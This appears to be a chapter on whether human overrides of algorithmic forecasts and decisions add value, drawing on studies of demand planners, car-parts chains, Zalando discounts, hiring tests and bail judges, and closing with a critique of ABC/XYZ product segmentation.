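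In one of their trials, three radiologists and eight leading computer models checked 500 chest X-rays for a collapsed lung. Overall, the radiologists and the models performed about equally well. All eight models flagged a collapsed lung in 148 of the X-rays (29.6 percent). Among these, the radiologists correctly cleared 19 to 48 percent of the patients without the condition, but missed 7 to 27 percent of those who had it.

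This result is weaker evidence of human expertise than it looks. The answers counted as correct came from a majority vote of five other radiologists, who may share the habits of the three. The comparison also used only the models' yes-or-no answers, when their underlying probabilities might have distinguished between some of the patients. The radiologists saw the same X-rays as the models, so they contributed a different interpretation, which a better model could learn.

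In another trial, people looked at photographs of groups who had attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each group had solved it. An algorithm was right 72.2 percent of the time, and the best-performing set of people 67.3 percent. Yet among groups that the algorithm rated alike, the people's guesses helped predict which had solved the puzzle. The people saw the whole photograph, while the algorithm used 33 features, such as group size and members' ages. An AI model can now look at the photograph too, so the algorithm lacked the extra information because of what the researchers had chosen to give it.

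### Correcting the input instead of the output

A planned promotion is the most common example of information that a person has and the model lacks but could be given. The marketing department knows the dates and the discount. If the forecasting software doesn't have them, the dairy manager sees a forecast of 40 pots and changes it to 90. If someone adds the promotion calendar to the software's data, it can estimate the effect from earlier promotions, and the manager no longer needs to make that correction.

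Other information is harder to give the model. The manager may hear from a customer that the school is holding a fair on Saturday, but the software has no field for school fairs and no data on past ones to learn from. A loan officer may feel that an applicant is hiding something but be unable to explain why.

When a manager corrects the model's input instead of overriding its output, the manager supplies only a fact and the model works out its effect. This helps because people with real knowledge often get the size of the adjustment wrong. The correction also changes the forecast for every product and shop it affects, and it stays in the data for next time. An override changes one order, and nobody can learn from it later unless the manager writes down the reason.

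Corrected inputs can still cause errors. A cancelled promotion that stays in the calendar will inflate orders across the whole chain. People may also count a promotion twice by raising a forecast that already includes it, so the screen should list the events the software has already counted.

*A Novel Hybrid Approach to Contraceptive Demand Forecasting* (2025) describes several options in between, including averaging the person's forecast with the machine's and using the person's judgement as one of the model's inputs. With the second option, the model learns from past results how much weight to give the judgement, much as the shop did when it applied a third of each adjustment.

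Language models add another option, because they accept facts in ordinary words. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people send messages to guide an AI agent that orders stock. A manager could tell such an agent about the school fair without waiting for someone to add a data field for it. The agent would still have to judge how much the fair would affect demand, and it may be no better at this than the manager.

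Language models can also check forecasts against known events, but less reliably. *The Forecast Critic* (2025) tested whether they could spot unreasonable forecasts when given the dates of promotions. Their best F1 score, which combines the share of bad forecasts they caught with the share of their warnings that were right, was 0.84 out of 1. They had trouble when past promotions had raised sales but the forecast showed no rise for the next one, which is the mistake a shop most needs to catch. Newer models may do better, but putting the promotion into the forecasting software avoids the problem.

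### Who has a reason to find out

The observer in Meehl's example happened to know about the leg, but most private information takes effort to get. For example, someone may have to phone the school to ask how many people it expects. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, use a mathematical model to show how the right to decide affects that effort.

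In the model, a firm has several options whose values are unknown at first. The machine has a fixed chance of finding the best one for the firm, and otherwise finds nothing. A manager can also investigate, and is more likely to succeed the harder they work. The manager's favourite option differs slightly from the one that is best for the firm.

If the machine has the final say, the manager's findings matter only when the machine has found nothing. The better the machine, the less often this happens and the less reason the manager has to investigate. If the manager has the final say, the findings always matter, so the manager works harder, though still a little less hard than without the machine, because its suggestion is there to fall back on.

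The table applies the model to invented numbers. The best option is worth 1 to the firm, and the manager's favourite is worth 0.8. The manager gets half as much from the firm's best option as from their own favourite, and the cost of effort rises with the square of the effort.

| Machine's chance of finding the best option | Manager's chance of finding out, if the machine has the final say | Value to the firm | Manager's chance of finding out, if the manager has the final say | Value to the firm |
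|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0.800 | 100% | 0.800 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.700 | 75% | 0.725 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.908 | 55% | 0.845 |

With these numbers, a mediocre machine is worse than no machine, whether the manager or the machine decides, because the manager stops looking for information. With a very good machine, the firm does best to let the machine decide, even though the manager will then find out very little. Athey and colleagues conclude that a firm may sometimes prefer a less reliable machine so that people keep putting in effort.

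This result is theoretical, and the size of the effect depends on how strongly people respond to such incentives. The fact-checkers' drop in effort when GPT-4o was certain suggests that the response can be large. Instead of using a worse machine, a firm can do better by rewarding people for the information itself, or by putting the manager in sole charge of some decisions, such as orders for new products, where what they find out will always affect the outcome.

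The model also suggests that if a firm tests its staff for private information after years of automation, they may have none because they stopped looking for it. The firm could then wrongly conclude that there was never any to find.

### What software can now read

Until recently, most prediction models used only numbers and codes, so anything in a letter, a phone call or a doctor's notes was known only to the people who had read or heard it. Language models now let software use much of this information.

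Anderson, Bjarnadottir and Reyya (2025), in *Paging Dr. GPT*, had GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024, answer simple clinical questions from patients' discharge summaries. Adding its answers to the standard data in a model that predicts which patients will die raised that model's AUC by an average of 5.1 percentage points. AUC is the chance that the model gives a patient who died a higher risk than one who survived, and guessing scores 50 percent. *Improving Hospital Risk Prediction with Knowledge-Augmented Multimodal EHR Modeling* (2025) reports smaller gains from physicians' notes, about 2 percent for predicting deaths and 3 percent for readmissions.

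In both cases, though, the software combined observations from a clinician who had examined the patient and written down what mattered. If a hospital automated the decision and clinicians then wrote shorter notes, the model would lose some of the information that made it accurate.

Even after a model has used all the data it can get, a person can still have a lot of information that it lacks. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. An AI system assesses each applicant using more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much and on what terms. A loan officer then interviews the applicant online for about 30 minutes, makes the final decision and records the reasons.

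Across 18,490 loans approved in 2024, Chen and colleagues estimate that the officers' decisions earned more than the AI's recommendations would have, by 0.21 percent of the loan amount. The gain was 0.46 percentage points higher when the officer's notes mentioned support from the borrower's family, and 0.44 points higher when they explained a lawsuit or an unusual movement of cash. It was 0.48 points lower when the officer asked for figures that the AI had already processed, and one point lower when the officer and borrower came from the same town. Talking with a borrower can give an officer useful information, but it can also make the officer too generous.

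Liu (2026), discussing the study, gives good reasons to doubt the average gain. The researchers couldn't observe how the loans would have turned out on the AI's terms, so they assumed that the same borrowers would have defaulted. But the officers lent more, and for longer, than the AI would have. If a larger loan pushed a borrower into default, the calculation wrongly counts that default against the AI too. The data also leave out applications the officers rejected, which probably makes information from interviews look more valuable than it is.

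An earlier randomised experiment by Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, avoids some of these problems. Half of a group of lenders received a slider that let them add their own judgement to a machine's credit score. According to Chen and colleagues, the lenders with the slider reduced their credit risk more than the others did, especially with private clients who had no social media accounts, probably because a machine can find little about them.

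Incentives seem to matter as well, as Athey and colleagues' model predicts. In July 2024 the Chinese company began counting defaults in its officers' evaluations. The extra gain linked to notes about family support then rose from 0.20 to 0.79 points. The rise was smaller or absent for the other kinds of information, and there was no comparison group, so the evidence is only suggestive.

Since loan officers write down what they learn, the lender could in principle give their notes to the model. *Can soft information survive organizational distance*, a study of a large European bank, finds that loan officers' written comments strongly predict which companies that borrow will default. The officer's remaining advantage would then be knowing what to ask. Software may be able to conduct the interview too, but it is unclear whether borrowers would tell it as much.

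Public information is easier for software to collect. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built at the travel company Trip.com that revises forecasts of ticket sales. For one Chinese air route, a model that used only past sales did not account for the 2026 Spring Festival, and its average error over the holiday was 263 percent. The agent looked up the festival, checked how sales had moved around it the year before and cut the forecast, reducing the error to 33 percent. A standard tool given the holiday dates still had an error of 156 percent.

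That example covers one holiday on one route, and the date of the Spring Festival was public. The agent did well at judging the size of the effect, which people often misjudge. It also kept the original forecast and recorded the evidence for each change, so a planner could check its work. But the agent was still overriding a forecast, so its adjustments have to meet the same covariance condition as a person's.

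Knowledge that people can't put into words may still show in what they do. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, gave GPT-4o conversations in which novice and expert maths tutors had responded to the same pupils' mistakes. The model wrote out the steps that the experts seemed to follow. Novices given these steps scored closer to the experts than novices given guidance based on interviews with expert tutors. The scores measured how useful, caring and human the replies seemed, not whether pupils learned more. The method also needs a record of experts at work, which many workplaces don't keep.

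AI can also reduce the information that people used to rely on. Cong, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI Age*, find that ChatGPT makes loan applications read better but reduces their soft information, the hints about a borrower that don't fit into a form. As more applicants use such tools, lenders will learn less from written applications, and live interviews may become more valuable.

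## What happened when people overrode algorithms

A company can find out whether its staff's overrides help by blocking some at random and comparing the results with those of the overrides it allows. Few companies have tried this, because it means ignoring their own managers for weeks or months. In two such experiments at chains selling car parts, overrides helped on average in one and hurt in the other.

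### Stocking car parts

A car-parts retailer has to guess which of many thousands of parts each shop will need. Stock turns over only about once a year, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), so a part nobody wants takes up shelf space for a long time. But customers with a broken car won't wait for an order, so a shop without the right part loses the sale.

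One US car parts chain built a tool that forecast demand for each part in each shop from local car registrations, the weather and past sales, and flagged poor sellers for removal. The chain's buyers, known as merchants, overrode more than half of these recommendations and kept the products.

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, tested how merchants' overrides of an algorithm affected profit at a retail chain. For 12 months, across more than 30,000 products, the chain followed the overrides in randomly chosen shops and ignored them in the rest. The overrides reduced profit by 5.77 percent.

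The loss came from mature and declining products, which made up most of the range. For growth-stage products, which are fairly new to the market, the overrides raised profit by more than 23 percent. A new part has no sales history for the tool to use, but merchants can ask its manufacturer how it is selling. Dealers repair cars under warranty and buy the parts straight from manufacturers, so manufacturers know about demand that does not appear in a retailer's data. In interviews, Kesavan and Kushwaha learned that merchants and suppliers talk about this demand all the time. The merchants' private information is therefore a plausible reason for the gain, although the experiment did not test it directly.

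Kesavan and colleagues reported an experiment at a spare-parts chain in which merchants could change the forecast that an algorithm used to decide what to stock. This raised profit by 4.92 percent compared with leaving everything to the software.

The experiment covered 17,476 SKUs from 96 suppliers, but only 24 merchants. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele report the figures needed to check the covariance condition in their *Web Appendix to "Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs"*. The merchants' adjustments had a variance of 2,361 and a covariance of −2,065 with the algorithm's errors, so they changed the variance of the forecast errors by 2,361 − 2 × 2,065, a fall of about 1,770. The adjustments averaged only 0.32, so the merchants were not simply correcting a forecast that was always too high or too low. Applying 87 percent of each adjustment would have reduced the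 variance most, but only by about 2 percent more than applying the whole adjustment.

Growth products again benefited most. The merchants cut the mean squared error (the average of the squared gaps between forecast and sales) by 61 percent for the 521 growth products, but by less than half a percent for the other 16,955 products.

The gain in profit was also very uneven. Kesavan and colleagues ranked the SKUs by the gross margin each earned the previous year (units sold times margin per unit).

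| SKUs, ranked by gross margin the year before | Share of total gross margin | Effect of merchants' adjustments on profit (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Top tenth | 61.7% | +0.495 |
| Second tenth | 21.0% | +0.233 |
| Third tenth | 8.5% | +0.071 |
| Fourth to sixth tenths | 6.2% | No clear effect |
| Seventh to ninth tenths | 2.5% | −0.006 to −0.041 |
| Bottom tenth | 0.2% | No clear effect |

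The top fifth of SKUs produced 97 percent of the net gain. The top three-tenths produced 107 percent, because adjustments to some of the less valuable products lost money. If the merchants had left the other seven-tenths alone, the chain would have earned slightly more and saved most of their time. But among established products, they adjusted nearly as large a share of SKUs in the less valuable half of the range (79 percent) as in the more valuable half (82 percent).

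Kesavan and colleagues explain the pattern by merchants' motivation, opportunity and ability. Merchants have more reason to think hard about a product that earns a lot, more room to improve the forecast for a new one, and more chance of learning something from a large supplier. Profit did rise more for products from large suppliers, but accuracy improved about equally for large and small suppliers, so a more accurate forecast is not reliably a more profitable one.

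The average of 4.92 percent also depends heavily on a few cases. When Kesavan and colleagues left out the most extreme 2 percent of observations, the estimated gain was still clearly positive but only about a seventh as large. Another chain could not count on the same average, since a few unusually good or bad decisions could change it substantially.

### Why the two averages differ

The obvious difference is that merchants in the earlier experiment overrode the final decision, while those in the later one corrected an input and let the algorithm work out each shop's stock from it.

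This explanation fits the results, but the experiments also differed in other ways. The earlier one dealt only with products that the tool had flagged as poor sellers. The later one included the chain's most valuable products, which produced nearly all of the gain. In the earlier experiment, merchants could override the tool only by keeping a product, so any fondness for their own selections would have pushed every mistake in the same direction. In the later one, they could move a forecast up or down, and on average they hardly shifted it.

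To separate these explanations, a chain would have to assign products at random so that the same merchants adjust forecasts for some and final decisions for others. Until one does, the case for correcting inputs rests mostly on reasoning. The two experiments had consistent results for growth products, though, and after the earlier one the researchers suggested a division of labour that would suit those products, in which merchants choose what the chain carries and the algorithm decides which shops get it. George Mason University adds that this would leave merchants more time to talk to suppliers, which is how they get their useful information.

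### Planners who change sales forecasts

Much more evidence comes from demand planners, the staff who check a company's sales forecasts, often in a meeting with colleagues from marketing, sales and production. Researchers can study planners without blocking their changes, because both the software's forecast and the planner's version can later be compared with actual sales.

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. At three of the companies, planners' changes to the forecasts improved accuracy on average. Large changes tended to help more than small ones, which often did harm. Upward changes were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction.

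*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) examines how people changed algorithms' forecasts at four companies based in Britain: a drug company, a food company, a maker of cleaning products and a national retailer. The food company's planners changed 91 percent of its forecasts. The drug company held 17 review meetings a month, which used about 80 hours of managers' time. Across the three manufacturers, the changes reduced the average error by 3.6 percentage points. Fildes and Goodwin calculate that allowing only downward changes would have reduced it by more than 20 points.

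*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier working paper on the same companies, gives the errors for each direction of change. It also includes the naive forecast, which assumes that sales will be the same as in the last period.

| Forecasts that planners changed | Average error of the naive forecast | Average error of the software | Average error after the change |
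|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 39.8% | 29.1% | 39.6% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 41.4% | 46.9% | 26.6% |
| Retailer, raised | 27.6% | 32.1% | 64.9% |
| Retailer, lowered | 24.5% | 40.9% | 28.5% |

Fildes and Goodwin attribute the difference between raised and lowered forecasts to optimism. Planners hear about a promotion from the marketing staff who designed it and share their enthusiasm. They are more realistic when they lower a forecast.

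The retailer's terrible figures are partly unfair to its planners. To keep shops from running out, they often estimated a level that sales would rarely exceed instead of likely sales, which is bound to be too high as a forecast. They called it a forecast anyway, and had never worked out what risk of an empty shelf was acceptable. Any manager who took the number at face value would have ordered too much.

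The retailer's software was also less accurate than a naive forecast, which repeats the previous week's sales. The planners improved many of the software's forecasts by lowering them, but the company would have done better still with the naive forecast. Some of the apparent skill in these studies is people correcting the forecasts of poor software, which better software would make unnecessary.

Percentage errors also distort the results, as Davydenko, Fildes and Trapero Arenas (2010) argue in *Measuring the Accuracy of Judgmental Adjustments to SKU-level Demand Forecasts*. If a shop expects to sell 20 pots of yoghurt and sells 5, the error is 300 percent. If it expects to sell 5 and sells 20, the error is 75 percent, although the forecast is 15 pots out in both cases. The measure therefore makes upward changes to forecasts look worse than they are and downward changes look better.

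Two other figures in the working paper avoid most of this problem, and both show a smaller difference. At the manufacturers, 34 percent of upward changes went in the wrong direction, against 28 percent of downward ones. The median error, which a few huge percentages can't affect much, fell slightly after upward changes, from 20.2 to 17.6 percent. So the typical upward change helped a little, and a minority of very bad ones raised the average error. Planners should be careful about raising a forecast, but the figure of 20 points for banning upward changes is probably too high. Fildes and Goodwin think a ban would be unrealistic in most companies.

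At the manufacturers, planners' larger changes were more reliable. Fairly large upward changes were in the right direction 74 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for smaller ones. For downward changes, the figures were 79 and 63 percent. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that planners make large changes only when they have solid information, because such changes take courage. Many small changes seemed to serve no purpose except to show that someone had looked at the forecast. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that people in review meetings change more of the forecasts they discuss early, before they get tired. Planners also readily found explanations for random movements in sales.

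In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025) used about 147,000 forecasts from six studies to test whether planners improved software forecasts by changing them. The changes improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the stock-keeping units (SKUs). Large downward changes did best, and upward changes were more likely to do harm. The study found only weak evidence that planners made good use of relevant information that the software lacked. They seemed to respond instead to cues that were irrelevant or not very informative.

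An earlier version of that study, which Doherty (2024) quotes in an article on forecasting methods, lists some of these cues. Planners reacted to the current forecast, the last error and their own last change, all of which were on their screens. One change tended to lead to another in the same direction. But none of the six datasets recorded why planners made their changes, so the researchers had to infer what planners knew from what they did. In such data, a change made because a planner knew about a lost customer looks the same as one made on a hunch.

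Because the mistakes are predictable, a company can correct them with a formula. Fildes and colleagues found that such a correction improved the planners' forecasts. It removes some of the planners' optimism but keeps whatever they know, which a ban on changes would lose.

Most of these forecasts came from fairly simple statistical software, and planners may treat AI differently. McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, studied about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was replacing a traditional system with an AI one, and ran two laboratory experiments. Planners made larger changes after errors by a system they knew was AI than after the same errors by a conventional model, but they made smaller changes as the AI system improved. So planners may change a new AI system's forecasts most in its first months, when they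 have seen its mistakes but not yet its improvement. Results may also depend on how uncertain the forecast is and how far ahead it looks, which Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023) emphasise in *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*.

### Measuring each step with forecast value added

Companies can run the same kind of check on their own planners by measuring forecast value added, the change in forecast error that each step or person produces. A company saves the naive forecast, the software's forecast and the figure after each person's change, then compares them with actual sales. Michael Gilliland's 2010 book made the method well known, and companies including Intel and Nestlé have used it.

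Suppose the supermarket does this for its yoghurt over several months.

| Forecast | Average error | Value added by this step |
|---|---|---|
| Same as last week | 9 pots | |
| Software | 6 pots | 3 pots |
| After the dairy manager's change | 7 pots | −1 pot |
| After the regional meeting | 6.5 pots | 0.5 pots |

The software is worth having. The manager's changes make the forecast worse on average, so the supermarket should find out which changes are responsible. The regional meeting seems to add value, but it undoes only half of that harm, so the final forecast is still worse than the software's. The supermarket should therefore compare each step with the software's forecast as well as with the step before it.

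Doherty (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of the Assumptions of Forecast Value Added*, argues that forecast value added analysis is useful once, to show overconfident planners how little they contribute, but wasteful as a routine. Doherty works for Lokad, a supply chain optimisation software company, and so has an interest in companies relying less on planners, but the objections still deserve an answer.

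Comparing a forecast's error before and after a person changes it can't show whether a single change reflected insight or luck. If marketing raises a forecast because of a new slogan and sales go up, the slogan may have had nothing to do with it. Gilliland also warns against judging anyone on one period. Luck is a much smaller problem over several hundred changes, because it helps the software as often as the planner. If someone's changes keep reducing the error over a long period, chance is an unlikely explanation. The comparison still can't show whether the changes draw on private information or only correct a constant bias in the software.

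Doherty's better objection is that a more accurate forecast may not be worth what it costs. Improving the forecast for a product that earns almost nothing is worth almost nothing, and a planner's salary may cost more than the improvement brings in. The car-parts results support this, since most of the gain came from a fifth of the products. But a company that knows roughly what one pot too many and one pot too few would cost can calculate value added in money, and it can leave the cheapest products out of the exercise.

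Departments can also game the method. Once managers judge a department by its value added, the department has a reason to make changes just to look useful. These changes are most likely to be small, and small changes are the least useful, so a minimum size would remove many of them.

Doherty also cites a forecasting competition on Walmart's sales, in which machine-learning methods took all of the top 50 places and a student with little forecasting experience won. This shows that a person can build an excellent forecasting model without knowing the business. But the contestants worked from historical data and the competition did not test planners' changes, so people in the business may still be able to improve such a model.

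Forecast value added works because the forecast hardly affects the thing it predicts. Shoppers want the same number of pots whatever the planner forecasts, although an empty shelf will hide some of the demand. But once a manager cuts a price, the company can't see what would have sold at the old one, so it needs an experiment to find out.

### Discounts at Zalando

Zalando, an online fashion retailer with more than 50 million customers, has run two such experiments. Its algorithm sets a discount of up to 70 percent for each product in each country, usually for a week at a time. Category managers, who each handle one part of the range, such as men's outdoor sportswear, can override it, but only by lowering the price further. Their prices accounted for about 7 percent of all daily prices and about 15 percent of revenue, but only 7 percent of profit.

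Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, describe good reasons to expect managers to set discounts either better or worse than an algorithm. The managers follow fashion closely and may spot a trend before it shows up in the data. But they set the same discount in every country, while the algorithm can set a different one in each.

Zalando ranked its managers' price overrides by the difference between the profit margins its algorithms predicted at the manager's price and at the algorithm's price. To be cautious, it experimented only on the half that looked worst, which covered 32,897 products in 12 countries. For 15 days, it blocked the managers' discounts on a random part of these products without telling the managers. It kept similar products in the same group because a shopper who finds one boot at full price may buy a similar boot at a discount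 instead, which would distort the comparison.

Without the managers' discounts, prices were 30 percent higher, sales were 65 percent lower and profit was 237 percent higher. Profit probably rose by such a large percentage because these products earned very little, or lost money, at the managers' prices.

Zalando then ran the experiment on about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days, blocking every override. Among products that managers had tried to discount, prices rose by 14 percent and revenue fell by 38 percent, but overall profit did not change detectably. Blocking the overrides that ranked in the top half reduced profit, while blocking those in the bottom half seemed to raise it, though the rise was too uncertain to rely on. Zalando could therefore keep most of the benefit and avoid much of the harm by accepting only the overrides it predicts will do well.

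This makes the good overrides puzzling. If the company's software could predict that a manager's price would earn more, the pricing algorithm could have chosen that price itself. Huelden and colleagues think safety limits explain why it didn't. For example, the algorithm isn't allowed to change a price too much from one week to the next, because its forecasts are unreliable for prices far from recent ones. A manager can go beyond that limit. When the manager and the prediction agree, the company has two reasons to think the larger discount is safe.

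On this account, some of the managers' value comes from being allowed to do things that the algorithm isn't. Zalando might get part of the same gain by loosening the algorithm's limits, though it would lose the manager's check. Blocking the managers' discounts also left a lot of clothes unsold, and the experiments' two weeks of results don't show what Zalando later got for them. If it had to clear them at the end of the season, the discounts cost Zalando less than the results suggest.

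### Hiring managers

In hiring, managers often make the decision with a test result as advice, so they override the test by going against its recommendation. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms hiring for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants filled in an online questionnaire about their skills, personality and likely behaviour at work. An algorithm rated them green, yellow or red based on how well people with similar answers had done.

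These firms' main problem was turnover. The median worker stayed only 99 days, and the first few weeks were paid training. The ratings predicted length of stay reasonably well. Workers rated green stayed 12 days longer than those rated yellow, who stayed 18 days longer than those rated red. An earlier abstract of *Discretion in Hiring* reports that introducing the test at 131 locations lengthened workers' stays by about 15 percent.

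Managers were free to ignore the test's rating. Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception each time a manager hired someone while a higher-rated applicant went without a job. They reasoned that if managers made exceptions only when they noticed something the test had missed, those who made more exceptions should end up with better workers. But in data on 445 managers and 91,000 people hired after testing began, among managers with similar applicants, those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner.

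The exceptions also brought no gain in productivity at the firms that recorded output per hour, which is evidence against the idea that managers were accepting shorter stays in return for better work.

Nobody assigned managers at random to make more or fewer exceptions, so this evidence is weaker than the experiments at Zalando or the car-parts chains. The data also don't record job offers, so some hires were wrongly counted as exceptions. If the green applicants turned a job down and the manager then hired a yellow one, that counted as an exception even though the manager had followed the test. The result is about managers who made many exceptions, so some individual exceptions may still have been excellent.

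### Bail judges, and how much people differ

Judges who decide whether a defendant should stay in jail until trial have a narrower task than managers, because by law they may consider only the risk that the defendant will fail to appear in court or commit a new crime. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large US city where an algorithm estimates this risk and recommends release or detention. Judges there often override the recommendation, for both low-risk and high-risk defendants.

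Comparing the judges with the algorithm is difficult because the outcomes are missing for half of the question. If the algorithm would have released someone whom the judge detained, nobody knows what that person would have done. Angelova and colleagues got around this in three steps:

1. They used the fact that the court assigns cases to judges more or less at random, so that the judges see similar defendants. Some judges release nearly everyone below a certain risk score, and their records show roughly how that whole group behaves. From this, Angelova and colleagues estimated the misconduct rate if a judge released all of them.
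2. They repeated the estimate for many different risk scores, to find out how much misconduct the algorithm would allow at each possible release rate.
3. They compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. A judge who is merely stricter or more lenient therefore doesn't count as better or worse at predicting.

The judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent chose their overrides no better than chance.

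The good judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, for similar defendants, and had similar politics and experience, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. So a court can't find its best judges by counting overrides or years of service. It has to look at the results, and it needs a lot of cases from each judge before those results mean much.

The better and worse judges differed in how they used information that the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances. The worse judges gave more weight to characteristics such as race. They also overreacted to recent events. After hearing a case in which a defendant on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they became more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants, and this did not measurably reduce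 misconduct.

An average for a whole workforce is therefore a poor basis for deciding who may override. If a court stopped all its judges from overriding the algorithm, it would reduce misconduct overall but lose what its best judges know. Letting them all override would mean accepting worse decisions from the other 90 percent. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges to look at the facts the best judges use, such as whether a defendant can afford the bail. A court could also record those facts and give them to the algorithm.

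## Volatility and the sorting of products

A retailer with thousands of products doesn't have enough planners to check every order, so it needs a rule for choosing which ones they review. One common rule, ABC/XYZ segmentation, sorts products by how much money they bring in and how much their sales vary. A company can apply it in a spreadsheet, and it gives sensible answers for many products, but it wrongly treats all variation as equally hard to predict.

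### Sorting four products into nine cells

The method has four steps:

1. Rank the products by the value of last year's sales, or by the profit they earned, and add up from the top. Products that make up the first 80 percent of the total are A, those in the next 15 percent are B, and the rest are C.
2. For each product, divide the standard deviation of its monthly sales by their average. The result is the coefficient of variation.
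3. Label the product X if the coefficient is below 0.5, Y if it is between 0.5 and 1, and Z if it is higher.
4. Combine the letters, which gives nine cells, and decide for each cell whether the software orders alone or a planner reviews its proposals.

Dividing by the average makes large and small sellers comparable. A standard deviation of 50 is small for a soap that sells 1,000 bars a month and large for one that sells 40. The cut-offs are only conventions, and a company can move them to fit the number of hours its planners have. A typical allocation looks like this:

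| | X (steady) | Y (variable) | Z (erratic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (high value) | Software | Planner reviews | Planner reviews |
| B (medium value) | Software | Software | Planner reviews |
| C (low value) | Software | Software | Software |

The reasoning is that a steady product gives a planner little to correct, and a better forecast for a low-value product is not worth the planner's time. The car-parts experiment supports the point about value, since a fifth of the products produced nearly all the gain. The point about steadiness needs more care, as four products at an invented chain of chemists show. There, A products have annual sales above $15,000 and C products below $5,000.

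| Product | Sales in the past year | Average per month | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation | Cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soap, $2 | $24,000 | 1,000 | 34 | 0.03 | AX |
| Sun cream, $10 | $19,200 | 160 | 163 | 1.02 | AZ |
| Shampoo launched six weeks ago, $4 | $3,920 | Too early to say | Too early to say | Too early to say | C |
| Replacement head for an old shaver, $15 | $45 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 1.73 | CZ |

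The software orders the soap and the shaver head, and a planner reviews the sun cream. The method handles the soap well. Leaving the shaver head to the software is also right, because a product with three sales a year isn't worth anyone's attention.

The grid classifies the shampoo poorly, placing it in C only because it has been on sale for just six weeks. Its weekly sales were 300, 210, 160, 120, 100 and 90 bottles, and if they stayed at 90 it would sell for $18,720 a year, which would make it an A. The coefficient of variation of these figures is 0.45, so a company that calculated it from weekly sales would label the shampoo steady, although sales have fallen by 70 percent since the launch. The company would then automate decisions about the product whose future is least known. Companies can avoid this by leaving new products out of the grid until they have enough history, and by ranking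 them on expected sales.

The sun cream shows a deeper flaw, which is that the coefficient can be high even when sales are easy to predict. The chain sold 20 tubes in January and 480 in July. A very simple model forecasts that each month's sales will equal those of the same month last year, which were 28 in January and 520 in July. Over the whole year, this model's errors had a standard deviation of 20 tubes, compared with 163 for the sales themselves. Dividing 20 by the average monthly sales of 160 gives 0.12, which makes the sun cream an X. The planner who has been reviewing it every week could spend that time on something else.

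The XYZ letter should therefore be based on the variation that a simple model fails to predict, measured as the standard deviation of its forecast errors divided by average sales. The model has to make each forecast using only earlier data, because otherwise a flexible enough model could reproduce the past exactly and every product would look steady. The model also has to be reasonably good, since a poor one makes products look more erratic than they are. This would have happened across the whole range of the British retailer whose software did worse than repeating last week's sales.

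Sales of the same product look much steadier by the month than by the day, because good and bad days cancel out, so a company should measure variation over the period that each order has to cover.

### Season, chance and lasting change

Even the corrected measure shows only how wrong the model was. Whether a planner would do better depends on why the sales moved.

With the right inputs, software can learn predictable changes in demand, such as a summer peak or the effect of a bank holiday, from past sales, so a planner has nothing to add.

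Random noise is often easy to estimate. If customers decide independently of each other, the standard deviation of the number of sales is roughly the square root of the average. For the soap, the square root of 1,000 is 32, and the actual standard deviation was 34. Almost all the movement in soap sales is therefore chance, which neither a planner nor a better model could remove. For the shaver head, the square root of 0.25 is 0.5, which gives a coefficient of variation of 2, so the measured 1.73 is about what chance alone would produce.

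Products that rarely sell will therefore nearly always land in Z, even when there is little to know about them. A planner who adjusts a forecast in response to noise only makes it worse, and the way to handle noise is to hold spare stock. For example, the chain can keep one shaver head on the shelf and reorder when it sells. If a new one takes a week to arrive, there is about a 6 percent chance that another customer will want one in the meantime.

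After a lasting change in demand, forecasts based on past sales will be inaccurate until enough new data have replaced the old. Suppose a shop sells 100 sandwiches a week until a rival opens across the road, and 60 a week afterwards. Software that forecasts the average of the last ten weeks will still predict 100 in the first week, 96 in the second and 92 in the third. By the time it catches up, it will have ordered 220 sandwiches too many. A four-week average would reduce the excess to 100, but it would also respond more to random variation when demand is stable. If weekly sales have a standard deviation of 15, chance typically moves the ten-week average by about 4.7 sandwiches and the four-week average by 7.5.

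Someone who knows about the rival can cut the order in the first week, and private information is most valuable in cases like this. People without such knowledge are poor at telling noise from change. Revilla and colleagues review experiments in which people respond mainly to the latest figures and too little to the kind of process that produced them, so they sometimes overreact and sometimes underreact. People also see patterns in random data and underestimate real trends.

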